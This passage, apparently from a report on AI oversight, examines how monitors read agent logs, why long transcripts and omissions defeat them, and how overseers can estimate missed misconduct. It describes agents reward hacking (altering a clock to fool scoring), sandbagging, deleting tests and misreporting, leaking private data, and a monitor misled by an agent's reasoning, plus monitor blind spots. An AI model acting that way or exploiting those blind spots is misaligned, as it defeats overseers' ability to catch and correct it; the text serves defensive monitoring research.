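Two rules about the content of messages were harder still. One forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else, and the other forbade transactions or data sharing that the user had not requested. The narrative ledger averaged 0.559 on them, close to guessing, while rereading scored 0.685 with the 12B model and 0.646 with the 31B model. The ledger reader gave the lowest possible suspicion score to 36 of the 43 runs that leaked private information. A reader can't tell from a ledger entry with an email's recipient and subject that the body contained somebody's phone number. The researchers did not check how often the ledgers had omitted such evidence, though, and the scoring instructions may also have lowered the scores by reserving the top of the scale for "covert" violations.

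Ledgers also caused false alarms when they failed to record who had acted. In τ²-bench, customers can turn on roaming on their own phones, but one rule forbade the agent to turn it on. In 14 runs that followed this rule, the narrative ledger recorded the change but not that the customer had made it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these runs, and all 14 when the rule was reworded. Among the other 247 runs that followed the rule, it flagged none with the original wording and one with the new wording. When the 31B model read the full trajectories, it flagged none of the 14. The narrative ledgers left a customer's action unattributed in roughly 237 of the 300 runs.

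The writer's prompt may explain part of this, because it covers each action's arguments, identifiers, targets, amounts and outcomes, but not who acted, what the user requested or what a message contained. Adding those items might fix some of the errors about attribution and message content. Long command output is harder to fix, because the writer can't keep all of it or predict which line a future rule will depend on.

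Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to make the ledger writer omit evidence. They did run a small test of whether the writer would adopt a statement added to the trajectory, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. Across 48 trajectories, the ledgers paraphrased the statement in at most five runs, and adding it did not significantly change any monitor's detection rate. This is weak reassurance, because the basic ledger monitor's accuracy on these tasks was only 55% before the statements were added.

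### Where extraction or a larger model did better

A short record can be made without a language model. The extracted list in the table gives each tool call in order, with any email addresses, amounts, account numbers, file paths and dates that fixed extraction rules could find. It scored higher than the narrative ledger on single-action rules and their reworded versions in both customer service benchmarks, though its lead on the reworded rules in τ-bench could be due to chance. It also used the fewest tokens on τ-bench, about 3,100 for seven checks compared with 13,700 for a narrative ledger.

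The comparison on τ-bench was uneven because, in half of the runs, the software could read tool-call arguments that were missing from the text given to the models. Extraction did much worse on SHADE-Arena, whose logs do not store those arguments, and scored 0.496 on the τ-bench rules that combine several facts. An overseer with detailed logs and a rule about a single action could therefore use extraction instead of the ledger, but a rule that compares actions with the user's request needs a record that includes the request.

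The 31B model reading full trajectories beat the ledger on SHADE-Arena's single-action rules (0.923 to 0.882) and on the τ-bench rules that require counting orders or adding up payments (0.905 to 0.825). It was also the best at finding covert sabotage without a specific rule to check, scoring 0.751 on SHADE-Arena compared with 0.560 for the structured ledger.

### Writing for one question or for any

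A summarizer that is told the question can limit its summary to the facts that help answer it. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used ledgers of this kind before *Write Once, Check Many* did. They wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of four kinds of violation in bank transfers, such as paying an address with one letter changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trajectories of more than 50,000 tokens, a monitor that read the whole transcript gave bad and harmless runs nearly the same average suspicion score. With the ledgers, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale for most kinds of violation.

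Even these ledgers could be too neutral. When an agent split a large forbidden transfer into three payments of $3,100, the model judging a plain list of the payments sometimes missed the violation. But wording the task neutrally, as extracting facts from a log, also avoided refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused between 80% and 100% of the time when asked directly to judge such payments, apparently because it interpreted the task as a request to help with money laundering.

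*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* introduces another question-specific method, extract-and-evaluate monitoring, in which one monitor picks out relevant verbatim excerpts and another scores them. On one coding benchmark, its detection rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method's. Verbatim excerpts avoid distortion from rewording, but the first monitor can still omit what matters. On SHADE-Arena, it often left out the most suspicious passages because it had classified the harmful task as innocent. *Back to Basics* (2026) adds the output of three analysis tools to the transcript, which significantly improved detection across six weak monitor models at little extra cost.

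A question-specific summary works less well when the question changes. In an early experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write and judge ledgers with several prompts. On synthetic bank transfers, a prompt that named the four kinds of bank violation scored 0.768 and a neutral prompt scored 0.618. On computer-use runs, which contained other kinds of attack, the neutral prompt did better, scoring 0.756 against 0.710 for the specific prompt after the researchers adjusted for trajectory length.

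The evidence for this trade-off is limited. It includes only 107 computer-use runs, and the specific ledgers also included a verdict, which may account for some of their lead on bank transfers. A second neutral prompt scored 0.667 on bank transfers and 0.664 on computer use, lower than the specific prompt on both. Leaving the question out of the prompt does not by itself make a ledger broadly useful, since the writer still has to choose the facts needed to answer later questions.

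Nagarajan and colleagues advise organizations to keep the original trajectories, because later checks that use only the ledgers cannot recover a fact the ledgers left out. Keeping the originals also lets an overseer test the ledgers whenever a new rule is added. If the rule concerns phone numbers in emails, the overseer can take a few dozen runs in which an agent sent email and see whether the ledgers recorded what the messages contained. If they did not, the overseer can have a model reread the originals with the new question in its prompt.

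## Errors in reading long records

Most models tested so far read long records less reliably than short ones. An overseer with enough money could have a monitor read every log in full, which would avoid losing information through search or summary, but these reading errors would remain.

### The text a model accepts and the text it can use

A model with a context window of 1 million tokens can process a log of 900,000 tokens, but its accuracy on that log may be much lower than on a log of 9,000 tokens.

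Developers long tested how well models read long documents by putting one sentence into a document and asking the model about it. Models came to score almost perfectly on this "needle in a haystack" test. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a study from Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models on harder versions. The researchers kept each question and answer the same and changed only the amount of text around the answer. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the answer had less in common with the wording of the question.

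Distractors lowered accuracy further. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. Four distractors lowered accuracy more than one did, and the effects were larger in longer texts.

Agents' logs contain many distractors. Suppose a monitor has to check whether a user approved the deletion of `customers-1130.tar`. A long run might contain approvals for other files, an approval for this file that the user later withdrew, and a message in which the agent claims to have approval. The monitor could mistake any of these for a valid approval and stop looking.

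### Harmless work around a harmful action

*Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, measured how transcript length affects monitors. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used any longer than 100,000. The researchers joined transcripts with known misconduct from the MonitorBench benchmark to transcripts of ordinary coding sessions. This added harmless work around the misconduct without changing the misconduct itself. In an easier test, they added a single, obviously harmful action to an ordinary session.

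The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. Each monitor gave a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They did not measure the false-positive rates more precisely than that, so the results are better for comparing one model at two transcript lengths than for comparing models with each other.

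The three monitors missed misconduct 2 to 30 times as often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as they did in the original transcripts. A monitor that originally missed 2% of cases would then miss 4% to 60%. Each monitor also missed at least one obvious act of misconduct in the long transcripts.

Detection was lowest when the harmful action was in the middle of a transcript. With 600,000 tokens of padding split before and after the action, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Detection fell much less for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Hong and colleagues found no notable difference among the 11 positions they tried in their needle test, so weakness in the middle does not affect every long-text task.

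The researchers tried several remedies, and most worked better on obvious misconduct than on the subtler MonitorBench cases:

| Remedy | Obvious misconduct | Subtler misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders after each tool call | Better | No better with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side |
| Training on transcripts with one inserted action | Much better | No significant change |
| Training on artificial approval logs | Slightly better | Worse |

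More reasoning usually improved detection, but not for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 did not use the larger reasoning budget, and GPT-5.4's detection did not improve with it on the lengthened MonitorBench transcripts.

Checking more often also helped. Instead of reading the transcript once at the end, the monitor reads it repeatedly as it grows, so any given action is recent at one of the checks. But each check covers the whole history again. Take a run of 400 actions that average 2,000 tokens each, or 800,000 tokens in total, and a price of $10 per million input tokens, the standard rate given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

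| When the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 0.8 million | $8 |
| After every 20th action | 8.4 million | $84 |
| After every action | 160 million | $1,600 |

Discounts for recently processed text would lower the last two figures. Reading forty separate pieces of 20,000 tokens each would cost only $8, but related steps would again fall in different pieces.

The misconduct in these tests was always confined to a short stretch of the transcript. The researchers expect misconduct spread over many steps to be harder to detect. Reminders or frequent checks might not help much, because each step may look fine on its own.

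### What newer models change

The successors to the three monitors in *Classifier Context Rot* are much better at finding things in long texts. In a common test, MRCR, the model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and must return the answer to a particular one, such as the third. With eight such requests and 1 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. On conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

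Current monitors may therefore miss fewer harmful actions than the May figures suggest. It is hard to know how many fewer, because MRCR gives the model a description of the item to find, while a monitor has to work out which of several hundred actions matters.

Scores still fall with length on a task that requires connecting many pieces. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between points and traces them outward from a starting point. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, according to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card. Some of the decline may come from the task itself, since Hong and colleagues note that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger network to trace. In a simpler version that asks only which points link directly to a given one, the same model scored 97.5 at 1 million tokens. Spotting one forbidden command is more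 like the simpler version, while connecting the instruction, the edit and the falling test count in run 0417 is more like tracing links and may remain difficult for longer.

### When long records all look suspicious

A monitor can also fail on long records by becoming too suspicious of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues measure this with the "suspicion gap":

```
suspicion gap = average score of bad runs − average score of harmless runs
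```

On a scale of 1 to 5, a monitor that gives bad runs an average score of 4.5 and harmless runs 1.5 has a gap of 3. If both averages are 3.5, the gap is 0, and the scores are little help in deciding which runs to investigate. The gap is negative when harmless runs have a higher average score than bad ones.

The researchers began with harmless runs of one SHADE-Arena task, in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays the user's debts to friends. These runs are typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long, and the researchers extended them to more than 50,000 by adding harmless email and file searches. They then placed a violation at the beginning, middle or end of each run and made a matching version without it, so any difference in score within a pair should come from the violation. They tested seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families.

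According to the paper's abstract, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher scores than bad ones beyond 30,000 tokens. The detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are milder: the gap between bad and harmless runs shrinks to about zero in the longest runs. Either result would make the scores nearly useless for choosing what to investigate, and the first would also make them misleading.

Length does not explain all of this. Sonnet 4.5 was consistently poor at detecting two of the four kinds of violation: paying the wrong person for a given role and spending from a forbidden budget category. The padding may also have had effects besides adding length. For two kinds of violation, it rose from about 10% or less of the text to about 47% as runs passed 30,000 tokens, so the mix of activities changed too.

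Every run was a lengthened version of one task, so 30,000 tokens is not a general limit on what monitors can read. The result is better read as a reason to test monitors on long harmless runs as well as long bad ones. An overseer who tests only bad runs would see misses rise and might tell the monitor to be more suspicious, which would add false alarms without making it better at telling bad runs from harmless ones. Short runs are a poor substitute for long ones, since results on them in *The Oversight Gap* did not predict which monitors would handle long runs well.

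### Noticing what is missing

In run 0417, the clearest sign of trouble is that two tests are missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models notice such gaps. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

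The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only when both are perfect.

Models were much better at finding added lines than missing ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% on lines added to poems and at least 86.2% on lines added to code. On missing lines, they scored 30.2% to 73.5% for poems and 29.0% to 35.7% for code.

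Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because of how they process text. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of its input that bear on the next word, and a deleted line leaves no text to weigh. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation, but a monitor's software can add placeholders only where it already knows something is missing. Extra reasoning raised scores by just 7.9% and used about 8,000 more tokens per document. Surprisingly, models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone trying to detect a single deletion.

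These models are more than a year old, but newer work finds the same weakness in a setting closer to monitoring. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI "scribes" that draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A second model often checks the note against the transcript, much as a monitor might check an agent's report against its log. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

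Eight designs for the checking model were tested on how often they gave a flawed note a lower score than the correct version, where 0.5 is guessing. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when facts were added or altered and 0.50 to 0.63 when facts were missing. When the checker saw a single note, as it would in practice, no design flagged notes with missing facts reliably more often than correct notes. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically changed how readily the checker flagged notes, but did not make its flags usefully more accurate.

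The checker was better at detecting flawed notes when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the flawed notes, with false alarms on 2.7% of correct ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

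An overseer can apply the same idea to an agent's log. "Did the agent leave anything out?" gives a monitor nothing to look up. A checklist for run 0417 would be more specific:

```
Did the final test run include all 50 tests?              no
Is each edited file one the agent was allowed to edit?    no
Does the closing message mention the lines removed?       no
```

The monitor can answer each question from particular records, but someone has to think of the questions first. People may be especially useful for this kind of check. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions in notes about as often as they caught other errors.

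### When reading less helps

Monitors sometimes do better with less information, as *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found in tests of sabotage. The search, summary and noticing rates from the example of the deleted backup give an idea of when this might happen:

```
noticed after search and summary = 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.48
```

A monitor that reads every log in full avoids the first two losses. If it still detects 80% of deletions, it does much better than the searching monitor. But if the length of the logs raises its miss rate from 20% to more than 52%, it does worse. That would take a 2.6-fold rise in misses, near the bottom of the range in *Classifier Context Rot*.

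Selective reading loses its advantage when the selection leaves out the evidence. For the backup lost through a settings change, the search and summary passed the evidence to the monitor in only 4% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.6% of all cases. Even at a detection rate of 5%, the lowest in *Classifier Context Rot*, reading the whole log would catch about three times as many. An overseer therefore has reason to search for misconduct that somebody can describe, and also to read some logs in full in case the description is wrong.

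The kind of text left out also matters. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well monitors can use a model's written reasoning, found that monitors generally did best when they saw everything the model had written. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did surprisingly well compared with those that saw only actions and final answers. Dropping routine tool output is therefore likely to be safer than dropping the agent's reasoning, although that reasoning can sometimes mislead a monitor.

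Average scores may not show some effects of removing text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report that irrelevant context can change a model's answers to individual questions while its overall accuracy stays about the same. Two ways of preparing a log could therefore have the same detection rate but miss different runs, so an overseer comparing them should check the verdicts on each run as well as the totals.

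A querying monitor can end up with a long context too. The fifty searches in the opening example would leave 500,000 tokens of results in its window. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four open models and found that long contexts led them to give premature, uncertain answers during searches. Managing the context and discarding poor answers reduced the problem. An experimental feature in OpenAI's coding software Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its window fills up and search the earlier text later. A monitor with a similar feature could return to an original record when its notes lacked a detail.

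The best approach also depends on the model. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five strategies, including questioning the agent and having models debate its conduct, across five models and two types of task. Reading the record directly was enough for GPT-5. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate without seeing the record itself. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained less from the strategies, which is a problem for overseers whose trusted monitor is a weak model.

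Models that read the same text and detect the same failure can still rate its severity differently. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding trajectories from 1 to 10. The study did not test the effect of length. Extra reasoning substantially improved the small models' ratings but made almost no difference to those of the best models. Averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model repeatedly, because repeated runs share the same bias. The reference scores came from a more elaborate set of models, so the results measure agreement with those models rather than with an independent standard.

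In one trajectory, a user had asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran a full production pipeline and altered live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2, partly because the pipeline had finished without errors, while GPT-5.5 rated it 7. With an alert threshold of 5, only GPT-5.5's rating would have alerted a person to the run.

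## How to estimate what the monitor missed

An overseer can check a monitor's precision by reading what it flagged. Recall is harder to check because the bad runs the monitor missed are mixed in with thousands of harmless ones that nobody has read. The overseer has to read runs the monitor did not flag, or estimate indirectly how many of them are bad.

### Lawyers who expected 75% and found 20%

The classic case is in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which studied two lawyers defending a company in a lawsuit. They had just under 40,000 documents to search, or about 350,000 pages, and wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches on IBM's STAIRS software and revised them until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, by which the lawyer meant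 that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be very large. They instead sampled the parts they expected to be rich in missed documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not returned them.

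Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20% and reached 75% for just one request. The 20% is an upper limit because the researchers did not count relevant documents outside the parts they sampled. They acknowledged that they might have found less than half of the missing documents.

Much of the problem was vocabulary. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people involved in it, and perhaps to blame, had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that returned relevant documents. The lawyers had little reason to suspect they were missing documents, since they saw only what the searches returned, and most of that was relevant. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, they averaged 15.2% recall, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference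 that could be due to chance.

Salton (1986), who had earlier published optimistic results on text search, considered STAIRS typical of the systems then in use. Search has improved since, so the 20% figure does not predict how well a current monitor would do. But like the lawyers, a querying monitor has to decide from its own search results whether it has found enough.

### Reading a random sample of unflagged runs

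The most direct remedy is to draw unflagged runs at random and read them. Suppose a share *p* of the unflagged runs is bad. Each draw then has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the chance that all *n* draws are clean is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
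p ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

An overseer who reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the unflagged runs are bad. If the true rate were higher, a sample of 300 would contain no bad runs less than 5% of the time. A check on 100 messages, such as the one METR made in its Hugging Face investigation, could at best show with the same confidence that the rate is below 3%.

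Rare events need far larger samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that occurs in one record in 20,000, the overseer needs 3/*n* to equal 1/20,000, so *n* is 60,000. At five minutes a record, that is 5,000 hours of reading, or about two and a half years of one person's work. (The rule assumes a store much larger than the sample. In a store of 100,000 records with five bad ones, about 45,000 draws would do.)

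A sample that does contain bad runs gives an estimate of recall. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and 80 of the flags are correct. The overseer reads 300 of the 9,900 unflagged runs and finds six bad ones:

```
estimated misses = 9,900 × 6/300 = 198
estimated recall = 80 / (80 + 198) ≈ 29%
```

The monitor has 80% precision but probably finds less than a third of the misconduct. The estimate is rough, because finding six bad runs in 300 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Recall could be anywhere from 16% to slightly above 50%.

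Even if none of the 300 sampled runs had been bad, the overseer could have concluded only that the monitor missed fewer than 99 bad runs, which guarantees a recall of just 45%. Guaranteeing 90% would have taken a sample of about 3,300 runs with no bad ones among them, a third of all the unflagged runs.

These calculations also assume that readers recognize misconduct. If they catch only 80% of the bad runs they read, the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*). Long runs are harder to check, since nobody will read 300 trajectories of three million tokens each. The overseer can sample single actions instead, but readers will then miss any misconduct they could detect only by comparing two distant steps. Random sampling may also deter some misconduct, because an agent cannot predict what will be read.

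### Reading more where misses are likely

Blair and Maron sampled only the promising parts of their database, so they could not estimate recall for all of it. Stratified sampling avoids this problem. The overseer divides the unflagged runs into groups and reads a random sample from each, taking a larger share of the runs in groups where misses seem likely.

Suppose a monitor has left 100,000 runs unflagged, and in 2,000 of them an agent changed storage settings. Unknown to the overseer, 100 of those 2,000 runs are bad, along with 20 of the other 98,000. The overseer has time to read 1,000 runs. A simple random sample would contain about one bad run, and the resulting estimate of the number of bad runs would typically be off by about 110, nearly as much as the true total of 120. Reading a random 250 of the 2,000 runs and 750 of the other 98,000 cuts the typical error to about 58. A simple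 random sample would need about 3,600 runs to do as well.

To get the total, the overseer scales up each group separately. With 12 bad runs found in the small group and none in the large one:

```
estimated misses = 2,000 × 12/250 + 98,000 × 0/750 = 96
```

The large group could still contain up to 392 bad runs by the 3/*n* rule, even though none were found there. That is four times the estimate for both groups together.

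Stratifying helps when the overseer can guess roughly where the misses are. Sensible groups might be runs that scored just below the alert threshold, runs with permission to change valuable systems, or very long runs, which monitors have tended to read less well. If the guess is wrong and every group has the same miss rate, reading more of one group doesn't improve the estimate. An overseer who hadn't thought of settings changes would have left those runs in the large group, which is a good reason to keep sampling from it.

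### Planting cases with a known answer

Instead of looking for misses, an overseer can create bad runs, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags:

```
estimated recall = planted runs flagged / planted runs
```

If the monitor flags 40 of 50 planted runs, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If it has also found 80 real cases, the true number is probably around 80/0.8, or 100. If the monitor flags all 50 planted runs, it could still miss up to 6% of such cases, because the 3/*n* rule applies to misses too.

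Planting known bad runs takes much less work than random sampling when misconduct is rare. Fifty planted runs give the same information whether real misconduct occurs in one run in 20 or one in 20,000, because the overseer chooses how many to plant. But the result holds only for misconduct like the planted kind. If the AI removes backups with a delete command in all fifty runs, the test would not show how well the monitor catches backups lost through a settings change.

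*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested whether models could find known errors in economics papers on policy evaluation. In July 2026 one model found 99% of the errors, up from around 30% for models eighteen months earlier. The test covers only errors that fit the researchers' classification, so the 99% does not extend to other kinds of error.

Planted cases also go out of date. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* calls for a nearly unlimited supply of reliably labeled trajectories, from sources that are easy to refresh as agents change. Among other sources, it recommends tasks that give an agent a hidden side task as well as its main one, so that the designers can establish with certainty whether the misconduct took place. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make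 monitoring possible are weakening, so recall measured on older agents may overstate recall on current ones.

Real incidents can also serve as test cases. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), a blog post about an Anthropic incident report, describes an AI review of more than 140,000 transcripts that missed the behavior it was meant to find. Claude had reasoned in writing that it was working in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read that explanation, but about 50% when it could see only the tool calls and their results. This weakness was not apparent from the size of the review, and it could be measured only once there was a known case to test against.

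OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, tests on simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits matter because neither kind of test measures how much a monitor misses in ordinary use. In March 2026, as IT Brief UK reported, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure this on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

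### Comparing two searches

The overlap between two searches also gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose search A finds *a* bad runs, search B finds *b*, and *m* of these runs are the same. If the searches succeed and fail independently, A should find the same share of B's runs as it finds of all *N* bad runs:

```
m / b = a / N

N = a × b / m
```

If search A finds 60 bad runs, search B finds 50, and 30 of these appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the searches found 80 different runs, so they missed about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many marked animals are in the next.

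This method doesn't require planting cases or reading random runs, but it depends heavily on the two searches being independent. Suppose another 100 bad runs all involve settings changes, and neither search can find them. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 200. Similarly, two lawyers who both searched for "accident" would have found many of the same documents and taken the overlap as a sign that they had found nearly everything.

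Searches that work differently, such as a keyword search and a model from another developer reading transcripts, are less likely to miss the same kinds of misconduct. Employees' reports could serve as the second search, but employees tend to notice conspicuous misconduct, which the monitor probably catches too. The only sure way to make the two searches independent is for B to be a random sample that people read in full. Then *m*/*b* is the share of the sample's bad runs that the monitor had flagged.

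Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. If the searches share three runs, one more shared run would cut the estimate by a quarter, and one fewer would raise it by half.

### What auditors catch on labeled transcripts

METR (2025) built MALT, a set of labeled transcripts, after using monitors in its own evaluations without a reliable way to test them. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. It focuses on two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating, for example by ignoring a rule of the task. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, which a model might do to hide a dangerous skill.

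The 103 cases of reward hacking arose without prompting. METR looked for natural sandbagging but found no severe cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. It then had a second model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's written reasoning.

METR tested its monitors at a false-positive rate of 5%, roughly what its researchers could handle during an evaluation. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the share of misconduct that the best auditors caught at that rate:

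| | METR, October 2025 | Hall and Thompson, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

A year of progress in models seems to have done little to improve the detection of sandbagging. One likely reason is that the transcript often lacks the evidence. METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning hardly affected the detection of reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code, but made sandbagging harder to detect. An agent that sandbags well may look just like a weaker model, and METR suggests that catching it could require comparing its results across many tasks. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped METR's monitors, but the same kind of text misled the monitor in Anthropic's review, so an overseer should test a monitor with and without access to the reasoning.

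The reward hacking figures may be too favorable. METR found those cases through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so MALT probably contains a larger share of easily found cases than real logs do. METR's monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

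Labels can be wrong as well. METR presumed that 8,229 of the transcripts were harmless without human review, and it estimates that 6% of those labels, nearly 500, are wrong. A monitor that correctly flagged one of the mislabeled transcripts would appear to raise a false alarm. METR therefore reported its results only on transcripts that people had checked.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the logs. The researchers had kept METR's original prompt for comparison, and they suspect a different one would have worked. In routine monitoring, an overseer has to count refusals separately, because software that treats every unflagged run as clean would include the runs the monitor refused to judge.

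### 6,500 flags, 1,600 of them correct

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low until the overseer applies it to a large store. Suppose 2% of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and the monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

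About a quarter of the flags are correct. At ten minutes each, staff would need almost 1,100 hours to check them all, and they would still miss 400 bad transcripts. If only 0.1% of the transcripts were bad, the monitor would raise 80 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one in 60 flags would be correct.

Lowering the alert threshold catches some of the 400 missing transcripts but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

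That is possible because an estimate of prevalence needs only the right total. The overseer can have people check a random 400 of the 6,500 flags. If 98 are correct, precision is 24.5%. Dividing by the monitor's recall, which the overseer might know from planted cases, then gives the number of bad transcripts:

```
estimated bad transcripts = flags × precision / recall
                          = 6,500 × 0.245 / 0.80
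                          ≈ 1,990
```

The estimate is very close to the true total of 2,000 cases, even though the monitor missed 400 of them and staff read only 400 flags. When the goal is to estimate a total, nobody needs to know which transcripts the monitor missed. But if an agent has deleted a backup or escaped its sandbox, the overseer needs to find that particular run, and a good estimate of the total does not help.

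The estimate will be wrong if the recall figure is wrong. Suppose there are 2,000 bad transcripts and the monitor catches 60% of them, rather than the 80% it caught in tests. It raises only 1,200 correct flags, and the formula gives an estimate of 1,500. Comparisons between months can still be valid if recall stays constant, because the error affects both estimates in the same proportion. But recall may change when a company switches to a new agent, and an apparent drop in misconduct could simply mean that the monitor is worse at detecting the new agent's misconduct.

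MALT cannot be the source of the 2% figure, because METR chose which runs to review and prompted models to produce many of the bad ones. METR warns that the share of bad transcripts in the dataset does not indicate how common misconduct is.

### Letting outsiders test the monitor

A company that estimates its own monitor's recall also chooses the test cases and decides which results to publish. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a proposal from Apollo Research, would have independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims about its monitoring. The proposal has six claims, starting with these three:

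- Coverage: monitors run in every setting where the company uses its agents internally.
- Capability: if a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it.
- Trust: the company can trust the monitors themselves.

An evaluator could test coverage by listing every internal use of agents and checking that records from each one reach a monitor. A random sample of runs would help show whether the list is complete. To test capability, the evaluator could plant examples of misconduct in the logs and check whether the monitor flags them. The evaluator would need separate evidence that the monitor can be trusted, because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor could recognize misconduct in a test but fail to report it in real use.

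Monitoring needs both coverage and capability. Monitors with a high detection rate still miss misconduct where they are not running, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running during the attack on Hugging Face.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes testing a developer's claims about its own safety one by one, so that evaluators can verify or refute each of them. It covers whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately, but not sandboxes or other ways of limiting damage.

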